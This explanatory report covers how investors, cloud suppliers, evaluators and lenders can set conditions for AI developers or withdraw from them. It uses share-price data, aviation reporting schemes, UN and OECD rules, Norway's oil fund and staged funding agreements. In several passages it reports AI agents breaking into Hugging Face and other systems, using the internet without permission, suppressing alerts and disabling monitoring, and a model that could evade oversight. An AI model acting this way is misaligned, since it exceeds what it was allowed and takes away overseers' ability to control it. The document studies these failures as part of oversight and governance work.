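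The loss estimated for the cloud supplier's departure is the less reliable of the two figures. A contract with a year's notice would give the developer time to replace most of the capacity before losing any of it. The developer could also protect its paying customers by cutting only the capacity it uses for research, so that it would lose little revenue but fall behind its rivals. A supplier that wants safer models would need to insist that the developer cut training before testing, and it can insist on this only while it is still a supplier.

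The evaluator's $3 billion depends on how it leaves. If it leaves quietly, customers may keep buying for months, relying on its last report. If it tells them that it has stopped testing and why, they can withhold their business. That gives an organisation with a handful of staff a larger effect than any shareholder in the example, but only if the customers have already written the assessment into their contracts.

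## How money and reputation distort the decision

Most partners have a financial interest in the answer when they estimate what their departure would achieve. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is an extreme example. By October 2026 it expected to have invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that private investors later accepted, that stake would be worth about $160 billion. SoftBank could lose its paper gain of nearly $100 billion if people decided that OpenAI was unsafe.

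### What keeps a partner in

Paper gains push a partner to stay and to keep quiet, because a large shareholder who criticises a developer in public lowers the value of its own shares. Borrowing against the shares adds to this pressure. In August, SoftBank took out a $10 billion loan secured on its OpenAI stake. 证券时报's *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial newspaper, states that SoftBank must put up more cash or repay early if the shares lose much of their value. A harsh public statement about OpenAI's safety could therefore lead SoftBank's lenders to demand cash.

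The Hugging Face incident did not deter the lenders. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that about 20 banks committed $11.87 billion in September to another loan for SoftBank's OpenAI investment, although SoftBank had sought only $10 billion. Banks earn most of their fees for arranging loans and selling shares only if the deal goes through, which also gives them a reason to stay. Some banks have other ties to AI developers. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks that SOC Investment Group asked to postpone Anthropic's listing, also helped OpenAI develop a version of ChatGPT for financial firms.

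Sunk costs push the same way with less justification. Money that a partner has already spent is gone whether it stays or leaves, but leaving forces somebody to admit that the spending was a mistake. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students chose which division of a company to fund and then learned that it had done badly. They gave it more money in the next round than students who had not made the original choice. A partner can guard against this by having someone who didn't approve the relationship write the recommendation on whether to continue it. (The cost of moving to another supplier is different. The partner hasn't paid it yet, and it should count.)

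Fear of losing access keeps evaluators cautious, as METR's investigators admitted. It affects investors too, because those who leave a private company may never get back in at a good price. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, which connects investors with private companies, says in Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* that he would rather buy SpaceX at $50 billion than wait until it is worth $1.75 trillion. An investor who thinks like that will tolerate a lot from a developer before selling its stake.

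### What pushes a partner out

The fear of being the last to leave works in the opposite direction, and it is strongest among lenders. Each may be willing to renew a loan as long as the others do, but none wants to be the one still owed money when the developer runs short. A single refusal can then start a rush to leave, as Chase Manhattan's did in South Africa. This gives lenders power over developers, but it is hard to direct that power at the unsafe ones. A rumour can start a rush as easily as a documented safety failure, and a careful developer with heavy debts could suffer more than a careless one with plenty of cash.

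A partner can protect its reputation either by staying as a constructive influence or by leaving to avoid any part in the harm. Most will be more persuaded by the option that costs them less money. New York City's pension funds could have sold their small exposure to Anthropic without noticeably affecting pensions. Amazon, one of the company's largest shareholders, has a strong financial reason to favor dialogue. Either choice might still be right, but when a partner's stated principle matches its financial interest, other people learn very little about the developer from that partner's decision.

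### Why automatic departures encourage hiding

Suppose a developer finds a serious failure that nobody outside the company knows about. If it cares only about its own losses, it will disclose the failure when

loss from disclosing < chance of later discovery × loss if found out

The first row of the table is an invented case in which disclosing a failure costs the developer 10 (in any unit of money), discovery of a hidden failure costs 30, and the chance of discovery is 0.2. Hiding the failure has an expected cost of 6, which is less than 10, so the developer hides it. Each of the other rows changes one number.

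| Case | Loss from disclosing | Chance of discovery | Loss if found out | Expected loss from hiding | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners leave after any failure | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Hide |
| Partners stay after a prompt disclosure | 4 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Disclose |
| Detection becomes twice as good | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | Disclose |
| The penalty for concealment doubles | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Disclose |

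The second row uses an assumed split of the original 10, with 4 for repairs and fines and 6 for business lost when partners leave. Partners can make honesty the cheaper choice by promising to stay if the developer discloses a failure promptly and fully.

That promise also weakens the developer's reason to prevent failures. In the first case, the developer hides a failure and risks being caught, for an expected loss of 6. Once partners promise to stay, it loses only 4. With better detection, the developer discloses the failure and loses 10, so it has more reason to be both honest and careful. Doubling the penalty for concealment would have the same effect if the developer believed the threat, but it won't believe one from a cloud company that can't afford to leave.

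The chance of discovery depends heavily on who was harmed. When agents break into someone else's computers, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, or other outsiders may investigate. In September the nonprofit research lab Transluce found several intrusions by OpenAI's agents that had not been public, and the Australian government confirmed that one of them had breached a health portal in June, according to The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks*. A developer that hides this kind of failure runs a real risk of being found out. When agents take over only the developer's own systems, no outsider has any evidence, and the chance of discovery may be far below 0.2 unless an employee talks. Partners should be most lenient about voluntary reports of these internal failures, since they are unlikely to hear of them any other way.

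The arithmetic also depends on the developer knowing about the failure. A company that expects to lose business over whatever it finds has a reason not to search its logs thoroughly, and can then truthfully say it knows of no other incidents.

### What aviation learned about protecting people who report

Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a hillside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same hillside. Nobody had told TWA's pilots about the danger, although United had warned its own.

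The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

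NASA has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will describe their mistakes when someone they trust offers limited protection, but much weaker evidence that the scheme prevents crashes. Flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The number of reports also can't show how common a problem is, because a rise may mean only that more people chose to report it.

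The FAA has a separate programme for companies, whose position is closer to that of an AI developer. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to report that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for about a week, and an FAA supervisor who was on good terms with the company let it. Two FAA inspectors reported this, and the agency later proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Partners that offer an AI developer leniency for reporting a failure should therefore make sure the leniency doesn't cover continuing the activity after the report.

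Aviation's reporting protections wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because they exclude accidents. They would suit near misses, such as the one in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission. An AI scheme would also need a body like NASA to receive reports, since NASA can't punish pilots and doesn't need their business. An evaluator that relies on developers for access to their models doesn't fit that role very well. Developers also lack one of the reasons pilots have to report near misses, which is that pilots will be on board if their next flight crashes.

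### How investors reacted in July and September

A safety failure could cost a developer money by lowering its share price, even if no partner leaves. Economists measure this effect with event studies, which compare a share's movement after an announcement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. A 2004 event study by Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan found that companies announcing internet security breaches lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, while shares in security firms rose by about 1.4%.

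Studying share-price falls doesn't work well for AI developers, because OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic had none until November 2026. The best-known fall after an AI mistake came in February 2023, when shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped about 8% in a day after an advertisement showed Google's new chatbot giving a wrong answer about a telescope. Nobody had been harmed, but investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

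In 2026, the closest substitute for a share in OpenAI was a share in SoftBank. News that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face was public by the evening of July 21 in New York, when PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) appeared, so July 22 was the first full day on which investors could respond. The calls for slower development came over the weekend of September 12, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Markets reopened on September 14.

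| | July 22 | September 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | Down 0.14% | Down 0.48% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Down 0.57% | Down 0.56% |
| Chip shares | Philadelphia index up 0.4% | Nvidia down 3.4% |
| SoftBank | Down, in a Tokyo market that lost 0.17% | Down as much as 13%, closing 10.7% lower |

Investors appear to have almost entirely ignored the failure in July. The Business Times' *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus* attributed the day's market moves to company results and oil prices. The S&P 500's biggest gainer was Super Micro, which makes servers for AI and had just announced more than $60 billion of new orders. Business Standard's *Japan shares slip as investors turn cautious before US tech earnings* (2026) also attributed the decline in Tokyo to earnings and oil. Two days later SoftBank fell 7.06%, which News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls 2.7% as AI Spending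 and Oil Revive Inflation Fears* linked to worry about Alphabet's AI spending.

The September falls were concentrated among companies that profit from building AI quickly. ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) reports that GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, was down 8% that morning and Constellation Energy 5.4%. Both expect to supply electricity to data centres, though neither has AI agents that might escape. Software companies that investors had expected AI to displace rose, with Autodesk up 7.8% and Intuit up 5.5% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Deutsche Bank analysts read the falls the same way, saying in Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE USA/Schwach* that the key question was whether the investment boom was starting to weaken.

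This suggests that investors punished the remedy much more than the failure, but other factors could also have pushed SoftBank's shares down on September 14. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, which makes expensive shares harder to justify. Oil was rising, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so SoftBank would have to wait for its money. Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* also cites SoftBank's growing debts.

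SoftBank's shares were also so volatile that nobody can work out from one day's fall how much Amodei's essay cost the company. They had gained 22% the week before Monday's fall, according to *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026), so even after it they were about 9% higher than a week earlier. They lost 12.53% on June 26 after a report that OpenAI's listing might be delayed, according to The Business Times' *Nikkei ends 4% lower as SoftBank tanks on OpenAI IPO delay report* (2026). On November 20 they fell by as much as 16.58% in a general decline in technology shares, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026).

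The rise in cybersecurity shares is the best evidence that investors took the danger itself seriously. CrowdStrike rose more than 10% on September 14 and Palo Alto Networks more than 7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cybersecurity Stocks Jump As Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Call Sharpens Focus*. Investors probably believed the warnings and expected attacks by AI agents to bring these companies more customers. Dow Jones instead attributed the gains to relief that AI might not displace such companies, but that seems unlikely because the shares had already doubled that year.

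The comparison may also understate the losses caused by the July incident. OpenAI's first statement made the incident look much smaller than it was, and the summer's failures helped bring about the September calls, so some of September's losses may have been a delayed response to July. Even so, a developer watching the market that year would have learned that an accident cost its backers very little and that proposing to slow down might cost them a lot. The market also rewarded speed. SoftBank rose more than 11% on July 10, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, according to Exame's *Ações da SoftBank disparam após lançamento do GPT-5.6 da OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for two days by then, and they began breaking into Hugging Face the next day.

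### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman announced the IPO delay in an interview on September 11. He said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of growing concern about safety, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). He said OpenAI still had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June. An earlier report, cited in Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*, had expected a public filing as early as September.

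The decision was costly for OpenAI, which lost $39 billion in 2025 and needs a great deal of new money, and this makes the stated reason easier to believe. A listing would also have put the company under quarterly pressure that makes safety delays harder to defend.

But people were already talking about a delay before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On June 26, Hammer's *SoftBank crasht zweistellig* cited reports that the listing might slip to 2027 because OpenAI was struggling to find enough buyers at a valuation of $1 trillion. Private investors later accepted a higher valuation, but in a much smaller sale than a listing would have been. OpenAI also had a legal reason to wait, because it would have been liable for a misleading account of the summer's incidents in its prospectus and was still searching its records for more of them. Safety concerns probably settled a delay that weak demand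 had already made likely.

Some analysts suspected the opposite motive, that developers talked about danger to attract investors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook argued that the largest companies were using safety to keep out smaller competitors and present themselves as the safest bet. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years. Rolfes' theory fits Anthropic, which warned of disaster in September and raised a record sum in November, but it fits OpenAI much less well because OpenAI gave up its chance to raise money that year.

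The delay made OpenAI more dependent on private money. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told Marketplace that the company had been raising funds from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds because venture capital alone couldn't supply enough. A private investor negotiating a large funding round can ask for terms that no buyer of listed shares could get. But private investors profit from buying early and have less chance to sell, so they may be reluctant to demand such terms. Everyone else loses the detailed account of OpenAI's risks that a prospectus would have provided.

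### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its own tests had raised concerns about safety and alignment, including that the model could evade human oversight in some cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards, Reuters reported.

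OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, and its rivals did not have to do the same. No major partner is known to have left OpenAI by then, which counts against the view that developers change course only when partners leave.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that engagement works, because nobody has shown that any partner asked for it. OpenAI was under pressure from Congress, the public and the discovery of new intrusions that month, and a second serious incident would have been far more damaging than the first. Even if no customers had left, OpenAI could consider what they would do if the model misbehaved on their systems, which is how Hirschman thought the possibility of exit strengthens voice. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since it kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A stronger test would be whether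 OpenAI would hold back a model for a year while a competitor sold an equivalent.

### When customers' concern reaches the developer

Customers can influence a developer without leaving if their worries lower the price they are willing to pay. In Nikita Tsoy's model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, this works when the businesses using an AI system are themselves harmed by its failures. A travel company, for example, suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such a business gains more from a safer chatbot, and the developer can take part of that gain by charging a higher fee. Tsoy finds much the same when the developer is also liable for accidents.

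The developer still tends to spend too little, because it receives only part of the gain. Let φ (phi) be the developer's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ρ (rho), also between 0 and 1, measure how well its general safety training carries over to each customer's particular work. If customers pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the model implies that

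developer's safety training ÷ the amount that would maximise everyone's combined profit = φ^(1 / (1 − ρ))

With φ and ρ both at 0.5, the developer does only a quarter of the training that it and its customers would choose together. If its bargaining power, φ, rises to 0.8, it does 64%. Customers who negotiate very low fees can end up with a less safe model because the developer gains little by improving it. They would do better to pay jointly for the extra training, but each bargains separately and would rather the others paid.

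In this model, customers' concern has the most effect when accidents cost them a lot and when the developer has many customers, because the same training protects all of them. Fines for accidents help by raising what customers would pay to avoid accidents. Competition among customers makes each of them spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, but it also reduces the profits that pay for safety, so total safety spending can fall.

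The model also assumes that customers know how much safety training the developer has done before they agree on a fee. A developer that conceals its failures can charge as much as a safe one, so better disclosure helps customers even if none of them leaves. Tsoy covers only smaller, routine errors, not catastrophic risks. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did not make OpenAI's model less useful to a travel company, so the company had no reason to pay less for it.

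Developers' research fits this pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about using human feedback better, which also makes chatbots more helpful to paying customers. None dealt specifically with the safety of many AI agents interacting, and two years later OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. The companies may have done unpublished research, and the July attack has probably made them more interested in the subject. But Delaney and colleagues had warned that this area might progress slowly without money from governments or philanthropists, who don't need a customer to pay for the result.

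## Setting conditions for staying

A partner that wants to set conditions for staying can use an existing procedure. Companies have long had to decide what to do about suppliers that use forced labour or poison rivers, and the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have published rules for making that decision. The rules are voluntary, but large investors and their lawyers already know them, so a developer would struggle to call a request that follows them unreasonable.

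### What the UN and OECD rules ask for

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), what a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved. A company that causes the harm must stop. A company that contributes to it must stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. The commentary to Principle 19 treats the situation as more complicated when a company neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business relationship links its services to it. A cloud company whose servers hosted a test that went wrong could be in that position.

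Such a company should use whatever leverage it has. If it has too little, it should try to get more, for example by offering help or incentives, or by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing what harm its departure might do. The commentary makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, one that provides something essential with no reasonable alternative source. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the problem, and should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of the connection.

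Setting shorter deadlines for more severe failures is the most useful part for AI. A partner might reasonably give a developer six months to fix poor record-keeping, but only weeks to stop agents from reaching the internet.

In February, the OECD (2026) published guidance for AI that describes three possible responses: continuing the relationship while the other company reduces the risk, suspending it during that work, or ending it. Ending it is a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the risk have failed, when no remedy looks feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. The OECD's advice on minerals, farming and clothing follows the same order, according to its *2017 GFRBC Session Note Responsible Disengagement* (2017).

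The AI guidance is more specific about methods than the UN text. A company can write its expectations into contracts, make future orders depend on performance, and warn the other side, privately or publicly, that it may leave. It can agree a corrective action plan with clear deadlines and measures of progress. The OECD acknowledges that leaving may be impossible where only a few companies build general-purpose models or make the chips. It advises a partner in that position to report the situation internally, keep monitoring and revisit the decision, and suggests explaining publicly why it stayed. A hospital could take nearly all of these steps without its AI developer noticing, so they may put little pressure on the developer to improve.

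In one of the OECD's examples, a company buys training data from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling graphic images. At first the buyer is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and takes no steps to reduce the risk, it may come to contribute to the harm. By the same reasoning, a bank that renews a developer's loan after a serious failure, and asks for nothing, is in a weaker position than when it first lent. The contribution has to be substantial, which probably excludes a pension fund with a tiny holding but not a main cloud supplier.

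Both sets of rules fit AI imperfectly. They were designed for harms that inspectors can see, such as child labour in a factory, whereas the most alarming AI failure may be a near miss with no victim. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The rules also set no time limit for reaching the "last resort", so a partner has to set its own deadlines.

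### How Norway's fund excluded companies

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas income, about $2.3 trillion, in more than 7,000 companies. Until November 2025, it had one of the best-known procedures for moving from dialogue with a company to excluding it. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies against published criteria covering products, such as tobacco and cluster munitions, and conduct, such as serious human rights violations and severe environmental damage. If the Council was considering exclusion, it invited the company to comment on a draft. It then sent its recommendation to Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund and made the final decision.

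The bank first had to consider whether talking to the company and voting the fund's shares might work better. If the facts or the company's future conduct were uncertain, the bank could place the company under observation, which meant the fund kept its shares while the Council watched for improvement. If the bank chose exclusion, the fund sold its holdings and published the reasons. The Council kept checking whether those reasons still applied, and the bank could readmit a company that had changed.

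The people who judged a company's conduct had no responsibility for the fund's returns, and they used criteria set before the case arose. No AI investor is known to have as good an arrangement. But the procedure did not require the bank to accept the Council's advice or to act by a set date.

In the summer of 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, because Israeli authorities had used its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi*, an Italian report. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told the Financial Times that the rules might also have forced the fund to sell its much larger holdings in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel, according to *Förslaget*, from the Swedish business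 site Dagens PS.

Stoltenberg called for action in a speech on October 23, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. On November 4 parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend new exclusions so that the fund could remain a "broad, global index fund", according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The vote came twelve days after the speech and halted a procedure that had run for about twenty years.

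The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) describes temporary rules under which the Council still looks for companies that breach the criteria and tells the bank about them. The bank can respond with dialogue and votes, and can sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. The Council can no longer recommend observation or exclusion. It can still recommend lifting an old exclusion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026). The fund can therefore readmit companies on ethical grounds but cannot newly exclude them, and Valori reports no new ethical exclusions since November 2025.

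A government committee proposed permanent changes on October 15, 2026. The bank would first try to influence companies and would decide for itself when to exclude one, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian business school where one committee member teaches. The Council would still assess companies but would not recommend what to do about them. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that the Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, has said he will resign if the government adopts the plan, because he does not want to lead an advisory group "without any power". Public consultation runs until January 15, 2027, and parliament should receive a proposal in the spring.

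The committee's preference for dialogue matches the OECD's, and the committee has reason to worry about large exclusions, since the fund covers about a quarter of Norway's state budget. But under the committee's plan, the institution responsible for returns would also decide when to give some of them up, and no other body would make a public recommendation that it had to justify not following. Brandtzæg seems right that this would make exclusion less likely.

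The dispute was about Gaza, not AI safety, and an AI accident would fit the fund's criteria only under a final category for other particularly serious ethical violations. But Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are among the largest backers of the leading AI developers. The fund could apply its rule to companies that had little effect on its returns, but lost the rule when it reached these three, which had a large effect. An AI investor can check for this weakness by asking, before anything goes wrong, whether it would apply its trigger to its biggest holding.

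### What a condition needs

A usable condition specifies a particular act, a deadline, someone who can verify the act, a consequence for failure, and a person who must apply that consequence. Most public demands lack at least two of these. New York City's comptroller asked Anthropic to delay its listing until it had fully addressed safety concerns, but nobody could have determined when it had done so. Hugging Face named specific things it wanted from OpenAI but had no consequence to impose if it didn't get them.

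| Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- |
| Improve monitoring | By April 30, an outside tester stages 20 escapes by agents, at times the developer doesn't know. The monitoring must raise an alert for at least 19 within an hour. If it doesn't, the next payment stops. |
| Be open about incidents | The developer tells its investors within 72 hours of any employee learning that an agent has left its permitted environment. Concealment ends the agreement. |
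| Cooperate with outside investigators | Within ten days of an incident, a named investigator receives all logs from the previous 90 days and can run the models involved. Until then, the cloud supplier provides no extra capacity. |
| Release models responsibly | The developer sells no new model until a named evaluator has delivered its report to the board and to major customers. A customer that hasn't received the report can cancel without a fee. |

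If monitoring must catch at least 19 of 20 escapes to pass, a system that catches 80% of escapes on average has about a 7% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 74% for a system that catches 95% and about 98% for one that catches 99%. A test that required catching all of five escapes would pass the 80% system about a third of the time. The longer test is fairly good at stopping weak monitoring, but it also fails the 95% system about a quarter of the time, so the developer should get a second attempt.

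Passing the test would still leave some doubt, because staged escapes may be easier to spot than real ones, and OpenAI's agents have suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The tester should therefore include attempts to switch off the monitoring, and should also keep its own record of events on a machine the agents can't reach.

People tend to neglect the last part of a condition, the person who must apply the consequence. If funding continues unless investors vote to stop it, someone has to call the meeting, win the argument and take the blame. Withholding the money until a certificate arrives means the developer has to do the persuading instead. An escrow agent, usually a bank, can hold the money and pay it out on fixed instructions, and it has no shares in the developer to protect.

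### A staged funding agreement

In an invented example, investors agree to put $6 billion into an AI developer after its AI agents broke into another company's servers. The investors pay the whole sum to an escrow agent, which releases it in four parts.

| Date | Payment | What the escrow agent must receive first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 15, 2027 | $1.5 billion | An investigator chosen by the investors confirms that it has the full records of the incident |
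| April 30, 2027 | $1.5 billion | The outside tester certifies that the monitoring caught at least 19 of 20 staged escapes |
| September 30, 2027 | $1.5 billion | The investigator has published its report, and the tester certifies that the developer's repairs work |
| January 31, 2028 | $1.5 billion | The newest model has passed the monitoring test, and the investigator has found no unreported incident |

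The 72-hour rule applies throughout, with a fuller account due after 30 days. The 72 hours start when any employee learns of an escape, because news can take a long time to reach senior managers. At OpenAI, a team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May 2026. Under this rule, investors would have heard by early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigator can read the logs, question staff and run the models. The developer may remove security details and trade secrets from the published report, but the investigator may say what kind of material was removed. If both sides agree on these terms in January, they won't have to argue about them during the next emergency.

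Under the agreement, if an agent breaks into an outside organisation, the investors hold the next payment until the investigator reports its findings. If the developer misses a condition, it has 60 days to try again. If the investigator finds that the developer concealed an incident, the agreement ends and the unspent money goes back to the investors.

Now suppose the monitoring catches only 16 of the 20 escapes in April. The escrow agent has no certificate, so it pays nothing, and the investors don't have to meet. The developer had $1 billion of its own in mid-January, just before the first payment, and spends $400 million a month more than it earns, about half of it on training new models. With the January payment, and after three and a half months of net spending, it has $1.1 billion left on April 30.

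If the developer repairs its monitoring and passes on June 29, it receives the $1.5 billion two months late, which is painful but survivable. If it fails again, it has $300 million left, less than a month's spending. The investors will then be tempted to overlook the failure, because they have already put in $1.5 billion and could lose most of it if the company collapses.

The agreement therefore needs a milder consequence than collapse. After a second failure, the escrow agent pays the developer $200 million a month for up to six months, and the developer stops large training runs until it passes. The payments cover wages, security and service to existing customers. They also make it less likely that a company short of cash will cut its safety work first. Since the developer could divert money from sales into training, the investors need its cloud supplier to confirm that no large run has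 started. If the developer still has not passed after six months, it has received $1.2 billion in monthly payments, the agreement ends, and the remaining $3.3 billion returns to the investors.

Terms this strict would work with a developer that needs the money. OpenAI raised $11 billion privately in the autumn of 2026, so investors offering $6 billion of a round that size could have asked for a lot in return. The same offer would not have won such terms from Anthropic, which raised almost twenty times as much that November.

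### How conditions fail

Some conditions fail because nobody can check them. An investor might want a promise that a model is aligned, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests that even the developer may be unable to tell. The investor can instead ask for something close to the real goal that an outsider can observe, such as access to records or a staged test. This costs money, though not much by the standards of AI. Half a percent of the $6 billion would pay for $30 million of testing. The larger problem is that the developer will work hardest on whatever the tester measures, and an agent that behaves well in twenty staged escape tests might still escape by a route none of them covered.

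Other conditions produce only documents. In an example that the OECD presents as a success, a coalition of investors began in 2022 to contact 44 technology companies that had no public AI principles, and helped push 14 more companies into announcing some. Principles can be a useful start, but a company can publish them without changing any of its tests. Investors do better to pay for demonstrated results, although these take longer and cost more to obtain, and a developer can miss them through bad luck. A badly chosen target can also make things worse. If payment depends on having few incidents, the developer gains by not looking for them, so the agreement should reward prompt reporting regardless of how many incidents are reported.

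Investors may also waive a condition because they want to stay on good terms. A fund that insists on its rights in April may get no shares in the next funding round in June, and that round may look very profitable. The developer can anticipate this. Suppose meeting a condition costs it $200 million, missing the payment would cost $500 million, and w is the chance that the investors will let it off. Then it saves money by complying only if

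(1 − w) × $500 million > $200 million

This holds when w is below 0.6. If the developer thinks a waiver is more likely than that, the condition no longer works, even though the investors may still believe it does.

One remedy is to require that any waiver be approved by someone who can't invest in the developer and be published within a few days. This makes the agreement more rigid, and a late signature could hold up $1.5 billion, so a short automatic extension for trivial delays is sensible. Publicity helps only up to a point, since Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rule openly and by a large majority.

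Conditions on funding can fail when a rival investor offers money without them, and this is the hardest failure to prevent. One remedy is to attach conditions to something harder to replace than money, such as computing capacity, though a supplier that does so may lose the contract. The other is for funders and partners to act together. The OECD encourages this, but almost always adds that companies must respect competition law.

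Competition law restricts agreements between competitors. Investors who finance a deal together can normally agree on its terms, as banks do when they share a large loan. The legal risk grows when competing funders agree that none of them will deal with a developer on other terms, or when their demands would reduce what a whole industry produces. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing the three fund managers of using their shares in rival coal companies to cut coal output. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. A joint demand that every AI developer delay its next model could invite a similar claim.

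A coalition of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have the most leverage but also the most legal risk. All three supply computing to other developers while selling AI models of their own, so a court might well ask whether they had agreed on a safety condition or on holding back a competitor. A coalition of pension funds would raise less suspicion, though it would have less to withhold from a developer.

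Investors could more safely publish a common standard, such as the monitoring test, and each decide separately whether to require it. They can share test results but should keep prices, supply plans and their decisions about particular developers to themselves. However, any of them can still drop the standard to get an attractive deal. Each investor could reduce that temptation by promising its clients in advance that it will apply the test, because breaking the promise would have consequences for it whatever the others did.

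## Leaving, and what followed when others left

A partner that leaves because its conditions for staying are no longer met, or because an agreed trigger requires it to, still has to decide what to withdraw first, what to say publicly and who will take over any safety work it was doing. A careless exit can leave a dangerous system less closely watched than before.

### The steps of a withdrawal

Most partners should start by withholding new funding. This is quick and reversible, and it can leave the developer with less cash, which selling existing shares does not. Selling can wait, because the seller gives up its votes and any right to information, and the buyer may care less about safety. An investor with inside knowledge may have to wait anyway. If the shares are listed, as Anthropic's now are, selling them before a failure becomes public could be insider trading, but declining to buy more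 is not.

Ending a service needs more care because other people depend on it. If a cloud company switches off a developer's servers overnight, hospitals that use the developer's model lose access to it, and the tools that monitor the developer's agents may stop working too. The company would do better to refuse extra capacity immediately, then reduce the capacity used for training, and keep customer services and monitoring running until replacements are ready.

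The partner also has to choose whether to leave quietly or publicly. Leaving quietly makes it easier to return and suits a partner whose evidence is confidential. But other partners learn nothing, and the developer can describe the departure however it likes. Leaving publicly informs everyone but carries some risk of a lawsuit. One compromise comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A departing partner could show the developer its statement before publishing it and allow a few weeks for corrections, or a day or two if people are in danger.

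Before leaving, a partner should write down which faults are unresolved, which tests it ran and who understands them. An evaluator can pass its methods and results to a successor if its contract allows that, and a supplier can preserve logs that investigators may need later. Confidentiality agreements usually continue after the relationship ends, and whistleblower laws mainly protect employees. A partner should therefore negotiate at the start for the right to report serious dangers to regulators and to anyone directly at risk.

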